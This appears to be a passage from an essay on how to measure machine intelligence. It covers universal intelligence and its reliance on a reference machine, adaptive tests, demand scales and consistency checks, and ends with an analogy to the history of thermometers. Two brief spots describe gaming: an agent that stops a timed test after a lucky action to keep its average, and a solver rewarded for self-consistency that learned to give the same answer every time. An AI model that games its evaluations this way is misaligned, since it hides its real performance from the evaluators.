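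Any of these machines can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so changing machines can raise a complexity by no more than the translator's length. That limit is more useful for measuring complexity than for ranking agents, because every bit changes a weight by a factor of two, and a change of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking here. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could alter a ranking, but they expected it to matter little for very capable agents as long as the machine was simple.

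Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score by almost the full range. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button. One possible environment gives no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with the left button, and the maximum reward forever to an agent that starts with any other. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the rest among all the others. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different button scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. They call the measure, which Hutter co-devised, "entirely subjective".

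In the fitness example, the weights stopped mattering if one plan was at least as good as the other on every signal. But for any agent, there is a computable environment that rewards it for doing exactly what it does and punishes every departure. Leike and Hutter used such environments to prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Ranking one agent above another across all these environments therefore requires weights.

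Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt rated machines by how briefly they could simulate each other, but it had no stable solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still treats the meaning of "natural" as unknown.

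*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) offers a partial repair. It allows negative rewards, so every agent has a twin that behaves as the agent would if rewards and punishments were swapped. It proposes using only machines on which the twin's score is exactly the negative of the agent's. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own twin, so it must score 0, and doing nothing can no longer score near the top. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives further reasons to want this symmetry, but describes other such properties as elusive. Symmetry fixes the zero point of the scale but doesn't determine how much board games should count compared with coin games, so reversals like the one in the table remain possible.

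*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* also suggests accepting the dependence as useful. Someone interested in chess could measure chess intelligence by picking a machine on which chess is easy to program. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it gives up the idea of a single universal score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step in the argument. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting those environments by simplicity.

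Universal intelligence needs no human reference, because its formula does not include any person's performance. It still depends on a criterion that somebody chose, because whoever applies it must pick a reference machine, and that choice determines which kinds of success count most. The definition of open-endedness similarly needs an observer.

### From a definition to a test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes how a computer can estimate the formula by testing agents on randomly generated programs in a tiny programming language. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had already explained why random sampling makes an inefficient test. About 16 of the simplest environments carry roughly 95% of the weight, so the same trivial tasks would keep recurring. Many environments also give the same reward whatever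 the agent does, so they can't distinguish between agents.

Their own design, the anytime test, uses only environments that meet two conditions. An agent that acts at random must earn 0 on average, and the agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards, so that one early mistake cannot make the rest of the session pointless. The test starts with very simple environments and very short sessions, perhaps a millionth of a second, because the examiner may know nothing about the agent's intelligence or speed. The environments become more complex when the agent succeeds and simpler when it fails, while the sessions get longer until they suit the agent's speed. The examiner can stop at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

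Including time creates an opportunity to cheat. An agent could act at random until it got lucky, then stop and keep its good average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by counting only the first n* actions:

n* = n × t / T, rounded down

Here n is the number of actions the agent completed, t is the time of its last action, and T is the length of the session. If an agent takes 10 actions in the first second of a ten-second session and then stops, only one of them counts. If it stops after a single lucky action, that action doesn't count.

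In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried out a simplified version of such a test on 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers at a university. They gave the same kind of exercises to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of the rewards each action has brought in each situation. Each of the seven exercises took place on a network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. The player had between 20 and 80 moves to identify Good and follow it. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't reveal which character was Evil.

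| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (random play earns 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference in average reward was far from statistically significant. Both did worse when the characters' pattern was more complex, as measured by how much a program could compress it, so the theory predicted to some extent which exercises would be hard.

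Insa-Cabrera et al. concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as the colleagues who took it. Q-learning had some advantages, since the researchers had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 practice sessions each. But they mainly suspected the choice of environments, which favoured simple ones. Simple environments leave little room for social behaviour or for building on earlier knowledge, and people are good at both.

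The researchers reintroduced a human reference by judging the test on whether it ranked people above a program they considered unintelligent. That criterion alone is a weak reason to doubt the test, since a test that must always rank people first could never show that a program is more intelligent. The narrow range of environments is a better reason. Researchers could confirm this problem without assuming anything about people, by checking whether scores on the exercises predict how well the same agents do at quite different tasks. If they don't, the test measures little more than skill at following Good around a network.

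### The same task for any species or machine

Two years later, in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) distinguished between whether a test can be given to both people and programs, which they call universality, and whether it measures intelligence properly. The trial had shown that its test met the first condition but not the second.

In their view, a universal test keeps the task the same and changes only the interface, the form in which the subject receives observations and rewards and gives its answers. The physicist Stephen Hawking could not speak, so a spoken exam would have measured his disability rather than his intelligence. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by sight, so a test with coloured lights could underrate them. A fair interface neither reveals part of the solution nor hides part of the problem. A one-to-one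 translation between the original and adapted forms would guarantee this, but the test could still be unfair because a subject may need a great deal of computation to make sense of a strange format.

Ordinary IQ tests are not valid for every kind of system, even when a machine can read the questions. In 2003 a small program scored reasonably well on many of them, although nobody thought it intelligent. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test calculated the difficulty of such questions from the complexity of the pattern rather than from how many people fail. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because the series alternates between one sequence that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and another that skips every second letter (a, c, e). People's C-test results correlated well with their IQ scores,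 but specialised programs could probably learn to answer these questions too.

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014) use the name universal psychometrics for the wider project of measuring abilities across the "machine kingdom", which includes any individual or group, whether artificial, biological or a mixture. *The Measure of All Minds* presents living things as particular cases within this set. The argument for the project is partly practical, because a new AI system may resemble neither people nor earlier systems, and a test designed around human senses, speed or knowledge could overestimate or underestimate its abilities.

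### Rating tasks by what they demand

A more recent proposal gives up the single score and describes each task by the abilities it needs. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, wrote 18 rubrics covering several kinds of knowledge and abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. A language model uses each rubric to rate how much of that ability or knowledge a question requires. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same method to pick small but informative sets of test questions, with GPT-4o rating each question from 0 to 5 on 16 of these scales.

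To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of the tasks and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model that reaches level 4 in quantitative reasoning but only level 2 in spatial reasoning will probably fail a paper-folding question that needs level 4 in both. Its percentage score on a mixed exam would not reveal the weakness in spatial reasoning.

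A program trained on the ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a particular new question correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. Predictions based on the ratings were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task than predictions made directly from the text of the questions, which is stronger evidence that the scales capture something about why tasks are hard.

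GPT-4o assigns the levels from the wording of the rubric, without data on how many people succeed, so a level of 4 does not mean that, say, one adult in a hundred could do the task. Finding that out would require testing a representative sample of people. Because the scale does not depend on human performance, it can still measure AI systems after they surpass people, whereas ARC-AGI-3 caps its scores at the human level. But people chose the abilities, and they chose ones with familiar names. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, may also misjudge the demands of problems far beyond what it can solve.

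### Finding errors without an answer key

Unlike the tests described so far, consistency checks need neither a correct answer nor a reward for each task. An evaluator asks a system several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed these checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, for systems whose answers nobody can mark. They found a chess engine that gave opposite verdicts on equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

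Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and nobody has to wait for the weather to know it. Lowering each by 10 points makes them consistent, and the correction helps whatever happens. The table adds up the Brier scores for both statements, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
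|---|---|---|
| Rain 70%, no rain 50% | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| Rain 60%, no rain 40% | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) introduces a general measure of inconsistency between forecasts, based on how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%. Trading on those forecasts, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, making 20 cents whatever the weather. When the researchers tested language models, the more consistent forecasters also tended to predict real events more accurately. Consistency can therefore give an early indication of forecast quality on questions that won't have answers for years.

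A consistency check can prove that something is wrong, but it cannot show that a forecast is true, because many different accounts are consistent and at most one of them is true. A forecaster who used Manila's climate records for Madrid by mistake could give perfectly consistent probabilities that were wrong every day. A consistent forecaster can also score worse than a contradictory one. If someone forecasts a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of no rain, and it rains, the squared errors total 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, far worse than the contradictory forecaster's 0.34.

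The link between consistency and accuracy could also weaken if developers trained models to pass the checks. A solver that Pu and colleagues rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to give the same answer every time. Whoever or whatever chooses the questions must also recognise which ones are related. This is easy with rain and no rain, but a person might not notice that two answers conflict when they involve concepts a machine has invented.

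### Starting from human judgement and correcting it

If no test is free of human choices, researchers can start with human standards and improve them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defend a version of this approach for language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They first describe two ways in which human-centred thinking misleads researchers.

One mistake is to treat every failure as proof that a system lacks the ability being tested. In one study, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, so the original test had partly measured whether the test-takers knew what the task was.

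The other mistake is to dismiss a success because the machine reached it in an unfamiliar way. If a network has learned a method of addition that works for any numbers, it can add, even if no person adds like that. A network that had only memorised a table of sums could not, because it would fail on new ones. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general, regardless of whether it resembles human thinking.

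They consider the objection that human cognition is the only sensible standard, since people are the one clear example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. They reply that researchers probably have to start with human cognition, but can treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for rather than a requirement. As researchers learn how the models work, they can revise the categories, and the inquiry can "drift away from its anthropocentric origins".

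The history of the thermometer shows that a measurement can develop in this way. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known that the first thermometers were right, with no thermometer to check them against. People relied at first on their own sense of hot and cold, and trusted an early instrument because its liquid moved one way in things that felt warm and the other way in things that felt cold. They could then use the instrument to correct that sense. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and people concluded that their sense of temperature was wrong.

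Later improvements relied little on sensation. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with different amounts of air agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air. This consistency check showed that the mercury thermometers could not all be right, but, as Regnault knew, it did not prove that the air thermometers were. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

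Early thermometer makers did not know exactly what they were measuring, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say the same of most intelligence tests. In the 2011 trial, the researchers rejected an instrument that disagreed with a firm impression, much like the first step in Chang's history. A later step would require an instrument reliable enough to overrule such an impression.

If models keep failing tasks that have low ratings on every demand scale, the list of abilities must be missing something. A program could search the results for a new scale that predicts those failures, even if it matches no ability that people have named. Researchers could then test the old and new sets of scales on tasks and models that were not used to develop either. If the new set predicted success better, they would have good reason to prefer it, even where it contradicted their idea of which tasks are hard.

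Chang's history only partly supports the case for a human starting point, because it shows that people began with sensation but not that they had to. A machine with no sense of warmth could have detected that air, mercury and alcohol all expand near a fire, and built a temperature scale from how well their expansions agree.

Temperature also differs from intelligence in having a known order that does not depend on the scale used. When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, so thermometers could converge on that order. No known fact ranks two agents that each win in a different environment, and Leike and Hutter proved that the set of all computable environments does not supply one. Researchers are more likely to improve on human judgement for separate abilities, where they can check a scale against success on new tasks, than to discover the one correct measure of intelligence.
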